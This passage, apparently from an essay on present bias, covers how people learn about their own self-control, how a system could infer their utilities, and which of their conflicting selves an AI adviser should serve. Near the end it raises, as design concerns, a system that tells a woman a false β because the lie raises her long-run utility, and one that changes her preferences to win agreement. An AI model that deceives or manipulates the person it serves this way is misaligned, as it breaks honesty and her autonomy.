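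Learning also carried over to a new task. About half of the participants moved sliders on both dates, and the rest switched to counting zeros in tables. Both groups ended up about equally close to the Bayesian benchmark. But the two tasks were similar chores on the same website, so the result doesn't show that what people learn about their behavior at work carries over to their behavior with money.

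Participants had expected to learn little. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann measured the value of learning by how much it improved a person's chance of winning a prize for accurate predictions. The actual improvement was 4.8 percentage points, but participants' initial beliefs implied an improvement of only 0.6. People who expect so little from experience may skip a trial period before signing a long contract.

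The published version of the paper, *Learning About One's Self*, concludes that such updating would eliminate naivety in the long run, but this extrapolates from a single round of learning. The table can also be read in a less encouraging way. Participants overestimated their work by about 10 points just before the first date and by about 10 points again just before the second, as both their forecasts and the amount of work they did had fallen.

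More experience doesn't always help people predict their own behavior. The phone users in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study underestimated their use in every survey. University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment, unrelated to present bias, in which the right first choice depended on what the participant would choose in a second period. Participants almost always chose correctly in the second period, but over 20 or more rounds they hardly ever took this into account when making the first choice. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann asked participants directly for a prediction, which may have prompted them to consider past choices that people otherwise ignore.

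### Experienced borrowers

In the payday loan study, the least experienced borrowers made the worst forecasts. Heidhues and colleagues point out that, assuming borrowers don't mind risk, inexperienced borrowers had an estimated β of 0.73 and β̂ of 0.92, while experienced borrowers had estimates of 0.86 for both.

If experience had taught people their true bias, β would have stayed at 0.73 and β̂ would have fallen to the same value. If people had kept their β̂ and blamed their borrowing on unexpectedly urgent needs, the measured β would have risen to 0.92. The actual measured β is closer to the second prediction. Heidhues and colleagues also note that experienced borrowers, like inexperienced ones, overestimated how much a cash incentive would reduce their borrowing. Someone who knew her β shouldn't make that mistake.

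The comparison is between different people, so those who keep borrowing may have differed from the others from the start. Allcott and colleagues also suggest that borrowers may have known their present bias (β) all along and learned instead how painful repayment is.

### Pooling early and late choices

Learning about one's own present bias causes trouble for a program that infers utilities from a long record of choices, because the early and late choices come from different types of planner. Suppose a monthly gym pass costs 1, exercising costs 16 and brings a later benefit of 24, and a woman's β is ½. For six months she is naive, buys the pass each time and stays at home. Then she realises that she is present-biased and declines the pass for the next six months.

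Three learners treat all twelve months alike. Each uses the person's true β (or assumes that it is 1) and explains deviations as softmax errors with α = 1. A fourth learner allows for the change in the person's beliefs about her own present bias.

| What the learner assumes | Best-fitting benefit |
|---|---|
| No present bias | Near 0 |
| Naive throughout | About 18 |
| Sophisticated throughout | About 28 |
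| Naive for six months, then sophisticated | 24 |

If every month is the same, she buys the pass with the same probability each month, and the chance of six purchases followed by six refusals is at most 1 in 4,096. A learner that lets her type change gives the same record a probability of about 9 percent. The naive learner estimates the benefit at 18 because she would then be equally likely to buy the pass or refuse it, so it treats a change in her beliefs as indecision about exercise.

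Keeping only the choices a person makes after learning about her present bias would avoid mixing them with her earlier, more naive choices, but it would lose information. A woman who has always declined a gym pass might be sophisticated or might not care for exercise. If another woman bought passes and left them unused before she started declining them, those purchases show that she once expected the visits to be worth the effort.

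### Treating β̂ as a hidden state

The learner can instead track her belief over time. If she is choosing between two possible values of β, as in the first example, the odds she puts on the higher one after action a_t are

odds_{t+1} = odds_t × [P(a_t | β = 0.8) / P(a_t | β = 0.5)]^λ

where λ is her speed of learning. At λ = 1 she follows Bayes' rule, and at λ = 0 her belief is fixed, as in the earlier sections. A separate λ for skipped visits would allow for motivated forgetting. Before each choice, the learner works out V̂ for both values of β and averages them using her current odds. It then applies the usual softmax formula and estimates λ and her starting odds along with her utilities.

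A fully rational person would also plan for what she will learn, which makes the planning problem much harder. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's participants barely anticipated their own learning, so a modeller can reasonably assume that people make each plan as if their beliefs about their own bias will not change.

People often have evidence that the learner hasn't seen, such as their years at another gym. The learner then needs a probability distribution over her belief, which I will write as f_t(μ), where μ is the probability she gives to the higher β. After each action it updates the distribution by

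f_{t+1}(μ′) ∝ Σ_μ f_t(μ) × P(a_t | s_t, θ, μ) × T(μ′ | μ, a_t)

where T is the chance that her belief moves from μ to μ′ after that action. This is a hidden Markov model, in which the observed choices depend on a state that changes out of sight.

Fitting the model requires a record that starts early, because someone who has finished learning behaves like someone who always knew. The record must include both choices that depend on foresight, such as buying passes, and choices that don't, such as whether to go on the day. Fast learning from a very optimistic start can look like slow learning from a less optimistic one, so a few forecasts made at different dates would help to separate the starting odds from λ.

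### Learning or a change of taste

Someone who stops buying passes may have learned about her own present bias, or she may have lost interest in exercise. The three questions about gym fees can separate these explanations. The woman in that example had a benefit of 30, an effort of 16, a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.8, and felt any fee on the day of the visit. The table gives the highest fee at which she would commit in advance to going, the highest at which she would predict that she will go, and the highest at which she would actually go. A negative fee is a bonus for going.

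| What has changed | Commits in advance | Forecasts going | Goes on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 14 | 8 | −1 |
| She learns that her β is 0.5 | 14 | −1 | −1 |
| She wrongly decides that the effort is usually 25 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Her benefit falls to 24 | 8 | 3.2 | −4 |

Learning about β changes only the forecast, whereas a loss of interest lowers all three fees. The woman who blames the effort makes the same forecast as the one who has learned her true β, so only the advance commitment distinguishes them. This assumes that the woman who blames the effort notices the real effort once she is at the gym. In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, her mistaken belief would also make her less willing to go on the day.

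By this test, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's participants seem to have come to find the work more unpleasant. Between the two dates, the share who wanted to commit to at least 20 screens fell by 12 percentage points, and the share who did them fell by 10. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann also found some evidence of learning about present bias, because forecasts on the second date were more closely related to what people went on to do, even after allowing for what they had wanted to commit to. According to Heidhues and colleagues, the published version contains strong evidence of learning about the cost of effort and weaker evidence of learning about present bias.

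A surprise change in incentives gives a second test. Suppose the later benefit of a visit rises by 10. The woman who knows her β is 0.5 correctly predicts that she will accept a fee 5 higher than before. The woman who blames the effort still believes her β is 0.8, so she predicts that she will accept a fee 8 higher, but she accepts only 5 more.

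## Choosing which of a person's preferences to serve

Even with exact values for a woman's utilities, β, β̂ and δ, a system that advises her or acts for her still has to decide which of her conflicting preferences to serve. In the earlier gym example, the joining cost is 1, the effort is 16, the later benefit is 30, β is ½ and δ is 1.

| Point of view | Join and exercise | Join and stay at home | Don't join |
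|---|---|---|---|
| Long run (β set to 1) | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| Her self on the day she joins | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Her self on the day of the visit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Her self when the benefit arrives | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Each self counts only the present and the future, so the fee no longer matters to her on the day of the visit. All four rows use the same utilities and differ only in how they weight the dates. The system could not learn which row to use from more data about her choices.

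### The long-run criterion

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes by a person's long-run preferences, which are those she would have in an imagined period before the first, when she has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally. In their view, present bias describes people who pursue immediate gratification from day to day, so the natural standard is what a fully informed person would wish for her future behaviour as a whole. They note that Akerlof went further and treated long-run preferences as a person's true ones. In his account of procrastination, today's costs seem larger than they really are, much as in an illusion.

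In 2015 O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledged that economists had not agreed on a welfare criterion, but conjectured that long-run utility would come to be seen as the best single one. They advised analysts to state their assumption and check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

The long-run criterion is hard to apply when a learner has inferred the utilities from choices, because choices alone may not determine its advice. The altered utilities described earlier fit all the woman's choices and leave joining and exercising worth 6 to the self who joins, but they reverse the criterion's advice. This alteration preserves the first self's valuations, but some others that fit her choices do not. A system that sets β to 1 therefore needs to know some utilities, such as the size of the fee, from a source other than her choices.

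### Comparing her selves

Some economists who study saving avoid choosing among the selves by applying the Pareto criterion within a person. They call one outcome better than another only if at least one self prefers it and no self objects. By this standard, not joining is better than joining and staying home, because the first self saves the fee and the others don't care. But the criterion can't rank joining and exercising against not joining, because the self on the day of the visit objects to exercising.

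O'Donoghue and Rabin think this criterion gives one self too much power. If the benefit were 31.9, exercising would be worth −0.05 to the self on the day of exercise, 6.95 to the self who joins and 31.9 to the last self, and the criterion still couldn't rank the two outcomes.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) raise a different problem in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Saving everything for the last day always counts as an optimum, because each self ignores the past and any other plan leaves the last self with less. This is true even for someone without present bias, who would never choose such a plan.

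A system may be able to change the plan so that the self who objects accepts it. Suppose the woman pays a deposit of 2 when she joins, gets it back if she exercises, and feels each payment on the day it is made. Joining and exercising is then worth −3 + ½ × (−14 + 30) = 5 to the self who joins, −14 + 15 = 1 to the self who exercises, and 30 to the last self. All three prefer this to not joining.

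### When the harm is large

A person's type affects both the size of her long-run loss and whether her selves agree about it. The cinema examples, with costs or rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a β of ½, show both effects.

| Task | Type | Saturday she acts | Long-run loss | Would another date be better for some selves and worse for none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Naive | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Report | Sophisticated | 2 | 2 | No |
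| Film | Naive | 3 | 5 | No |
| Film | Sophisticated | 1 | 10 | Yes |

Every self of the naive report-writer would rather she had written the report on the first Saturday, because even on that day a cost of 3 is less than half of 13. The sophisticated woman's loss of 2 is open to dispute, because her first self prefers the delay.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find the same pattern for any task that someone does exactly once. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated person always chooses a Pareto-optimal plan and a naive person may not. When rewards are immediate, the reverse is true. The cases in which the plan may not be Pareto-optimal are also those in which a tiny bias can cause a loss near the maximum. So the worst losses can occur without any conflict between the selves, and a system can try to prevent those losses without deciding which self has authority.

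The same is true of the almost sophisticated woman who waits until the last day in Sarver's task with growing costs. All ten of her selves would have preferred the first day.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's result assumes a limit on how large any single cost or reward can be. Without that limit, even a person with β close to 1 can lose a very large amount in one decision, because she will accept a later harm of up to 1/β times an immediate reward.

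### Respecting only choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel want a standard that relies on choices alone. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses differently on different days, they respect both choices and leave x and y unranked. They prove that no rule settles more comparisons without overruling a choice.

Bernheim and Rangel say that when a person's earlier and later decisions conflict, their choices can't settle which one to trust. They note that some would trust the earlier decision, because distance protects a person from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar.

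For sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic preferences, they work out exactly what the rule implies if every conceivable choice counts. Plan x is better than plan y only if

u(x₁) + βδu(x₂) + (βδ)²u(x₃) + … > u(y₁) + βδu(y₂) + βδ²u(y₃) + …

where the worst possible day has a utility of 0. The left side discounts x more steeply than today's self does, which makes the test hard to pass.

In the gym example, suppose an ordinary day is worth 16. Not joining gives her 16, 16 and 16, while joining and exercising gives her 15, 0 and 46. The left side for joining and exercising is 26.5 and the right side for not joining is 32, so joining isn't better. In the reverse comparison, the left side for not joining is 28 and the right side for joining and exercising is 38, so not joining isn't better either.

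Under the rule, we can't even condemn a wasted membership, which gives her 15, 16 and 16. Suppose that if she doesn't join, she will be offered a treat on the second day that makes that day worth 25 and the third worth 0. She would take it, because 25 is more than 16 + ½ × 16 = 24. Foreseeing this, she values not joining at 16 + ½ × 25 = 28.5. If joining kept her away from the treat, it would be worth 15 + ½ × 32 = 31, so she would join and waste the fee. She would choose this even though she could have had three ordinary days, which are better.

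Bernheim and Rangel warn that the rule may settle few choices over long periods. Suppose β is 0.95, δ is 1 and a period is a day. For the rule to rank one steady stream of daily utility above another, the first must be 11 percent larger if both last a week, 82 percent larger if they last 30 days and more than 17 times as large if they last a year. The rule can therefore help with short-term choices, such as when to do a chore due on Friday, but it is of little help with retirement.

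They therefore let an analyst exclude some choices, such as those people make when confused or manipulated, as long as the analyst justifies the exclusions. They say that some exclusions support the long-run criterion, so the dispute is then about which choices to exclude.

They also hold that choices guide judgments about welfare because they are choices, not because they reveal something underneath. Bernheim defends the same position elsewhere, arguing that attempts to infer or measure well-being itself run into serious conceptual difficulties. On this view, the learner's estimates of utilities and β only help to predict what the woman would choose in situations nobody has observed.

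### Deferring to the present self

A system could instead obey whichever self is present. It would sign the woman up for the gym and then, on the day of the visit, help her stay at home. If it also planned each step as if her later selves would follow the plan, it would make the same mistakes as a naive planner, such as rescheduling work on the report until only the last Saturday was left.

It is unclear how to defer to a person whose earlier and later selves give conflicting instructions. On the day she joins, the woman might buy a contract that forces her to go, and on the day of the visit she would pay up to 1 to get out of it. A system that always obeys the latest instruction can't offer her a binding contract, so it fails the earlier self who asked for one.

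The alternative is to defer to the first self and carry out her plan, as a resolute planner would. But which self comes first depends on when the system starts. If it starts on the first Saturday, the first self wants the report written on the second, but if it starts a week later, the first self wants it written on the third. The long-run criterion avoids this problem because it ranks the remaining dates in the same order whenever the system starts.

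### Whether there is a rational self underneath

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, call decisions bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Setting β to 1 is another way to reconstruct such choices. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would come to have consistent preferences.

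In one thought experiment, someone has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it is displayed prominently. The improved Joe might be too, because being drawn to a cake at the front of the counter need not involve any error of reasoning.

In the snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they chose unhealthy snacks more often if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they decided after lunch. Both choices were made a week before the snacks would be eaten, so β affected neither. An analyst who uses the long-run criterion must therefore still decide whether to ask a worker after lunch or in the late afternoon.

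The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends reconstructing preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, preferences are more like judgements than feelings, so they can be mistaken. They are usually good evidence of what benefits a person, but her well-being doesn't consist of satisfying them. An analyst should trust them less when they come from flaws such as myopia or acting against one's better judgement. This lets Hausman discount the choice to stay at home without claiming that a perfectly rational self chose otherwise. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply, *On the Econ within*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

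*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on the difference between procedural rationality, which is roughly how well a person reasons, and structural rationality, which is roughly whether her attitudes fit together. On this view, an adviser could look for a coherent version of the woman's preferences without assuming that an agent inside her already holds it.

But coherence alone doesn't determine the advice. The woman's selves all agree that tomorrow counts half as much as today and that any two future days count equally. No constant discount rate fits both judgements. A constant rate that keeps the second judgement gives weights of 1, 1 and 1, which make joining and exercising worth 13. If the rate keeps the first judgement instead, the weights are 1, ½ and ¼, and the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5. Both sets of weights are consistent, but they lead to opposite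 advice. An adviser needs a further reason to prefer equal weights, such as Akerlof's claim that the extra weight on today is an illusion.

These objections also apply to the claim that a system is not paternalistic. Thoma (2020), who considers the critique powerful, asks how welfare economics can respect people's own judgements when their choices don't express a single ranking. A system that sets β to 1 can be described as using the woman's own utilities, but it also overrules the weights she uses every time she acts.

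### Correcting a forecast

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Their example is a household that pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy. An observer can identify this mistake from the prices, without considering the household's tastes. A forecast can also be checked independently of a person's tastes. If a woman expects to go to the gym and doesn't go, her forecast was wrong, whether or not she had good reasons to stay at home.

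β and β̂ therefore call for different treatment. Someone who regards β as a legitimate preference can still object when a gym profits from a wrong β̂. If the naive woman learns that she would stay at home, she saves the fee of 1, and none of her selves is worse off. A system can give her this information without taking a position on how much she ought to care about the present.

Learning about one's own present bias usually helps when costs are immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, for a one-time task with immediate costs, a sophisticated person does at least as well in the long run as a naive one. If she acts earlier, it is because she prefers acting today to what would happen if she waited, even though she exaggerates today's cost.

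When rewards are immediate, telling a naive person about her present bias can leave her worse off. The naive woman with the cinema coupon sees the film worth 8, but if she knew her β she would see the one worth 3. That would be worse even by her preferences on the first Saturday, when she values the later film at 4. The remedy is to give her the information together with a way to commit. On the first Saturday, she would value committing to the best film at 6.5, so she would accept.

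A system that maximized only long-run utility might mislead the person it serves. In the report example, a woman whose β is ½ loses 5 units of utility if she knows her β, but only 3 if she believes it is 0.62, because she then writes the report immediately. The system would do best by telling her that her β is 0.62. If its designers object, they need a separate rule that what it tells her about herself must be accurate, because no choice of β in its objective will ensure this.

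### What a system could maximise

These standards suggest three objectives. The system could maximise the woman's long-run utility, Σδᵗuₜ, which sets β to 1. It could carry out the plan that best satisfies the first self's preferences, keeping her β. Or it could start from what she would do without help and make only changes that benefit at least one self and harm none, judged by what would actually happen.

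| Person | Set β to 1 | First day's plan | Changes that harm no self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, report | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Move from Saturday 4 to 1 or 2 |
| Sophisticated, report | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Leave at Saturday 2 |
| Naive, film | Saturday 4 | Saturday 4 | Leave at Saturday 3 |
| Sophisticated, film | Saturday 4 | Saturday 4 | Move from Saturday 1 to 3 or 4 |
| Naive, gym | Join and go | Join and go | Don't join |
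| Sophisticated, gym | Join and go | Join and go | Leave as a non-member |

Neither the fourth Saturday for the naive report-writer nor the first for the sophisticated filmgoer is best under any of the objectives, so a system can help both people without settling which objective to use. For the gym, the system could use the third objective and add the deposit of 2. Joining and going then benefits every self of both women.

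The naive woman would turn the deposit down, though. She expects to go anyway, so joining is worth 6 to her without the deposit and 5 with it. Whether she accepts the change depends on whether the system asks her before or after correcting her forecast, and if it asks before, her answer will be based on a misunderstanding of the offer.

The first two objectives also require more control. On the third Saturday, the woman with the coupon wants to see that week's film, and a system that maximises her long-run utility must either withhold the coupon or persuade her to wait. A system that can only advise would have to plan around her real behaviour, so its model of her must still include β and β̂ even though its objective sets β to 1.

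### Systems that reward impulse

Recommendation systems often maximise engagement, which can serve a user's impulsive preferences over her reflective ones. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side determines how long she continues. Shirali treats the reflective side's rewards as her true interests. For example, a person at work may want calm music but listen for longer when the system plays a favourite singer, who distracts her.

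To change what the system offers, the user has to refuse things she would have enjoyed. Suppose she listens to the singer for 30 minutes on average once she starts, and to calm music for 10. If she always starts whatever the system plays, it gets more listening time by playing the singer. Calm music becomes the better choice for the system only if she accepts the singer less than a third of the time, and she gives up some pleasure now each time she refuses.

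Shirali proves that users who look ahead beyond a critical horizon can steer the system towards their interests, while the system steers other users towards its own objective. This horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings them no benefit. The signal lets a user's reflective side express a dislike without giving up the item.

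The model assumes that the reflective side takes into account how long the impulsive side will keep listening, so in this respect its users are sophisticated. A naive user would see less reason to refuse, because she expects to stop listening when she should. The model also treats what the user intends during a session as the preference to serve. The same person may really want the singer when she is relaxing in the evening, and the system should then play him.

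A system may also change the preferences it is trying to serve. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values) and place present bias in the first. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence all four, so designers should govern how people's preferences develop instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. Their conditions for doing so include that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the system does not manipulate them.

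Present bias shows why this condition matters, because a system that seeks only agreement among the woman's selves could get it by changing them. If it raised her β from 0.5 to 0.6, exercising would be worth −16 + 18 = 2 to her on the day, so she would go and that self would not object.

What she endorses on reflection still depends on when the system asks her. The week before a visit, she would approve of going if the benefit were above 16, but on the day she would approve only if it were above 32. Afterwards the effort is in the past, so she would be glad to have gone even if the benefit were only 5.
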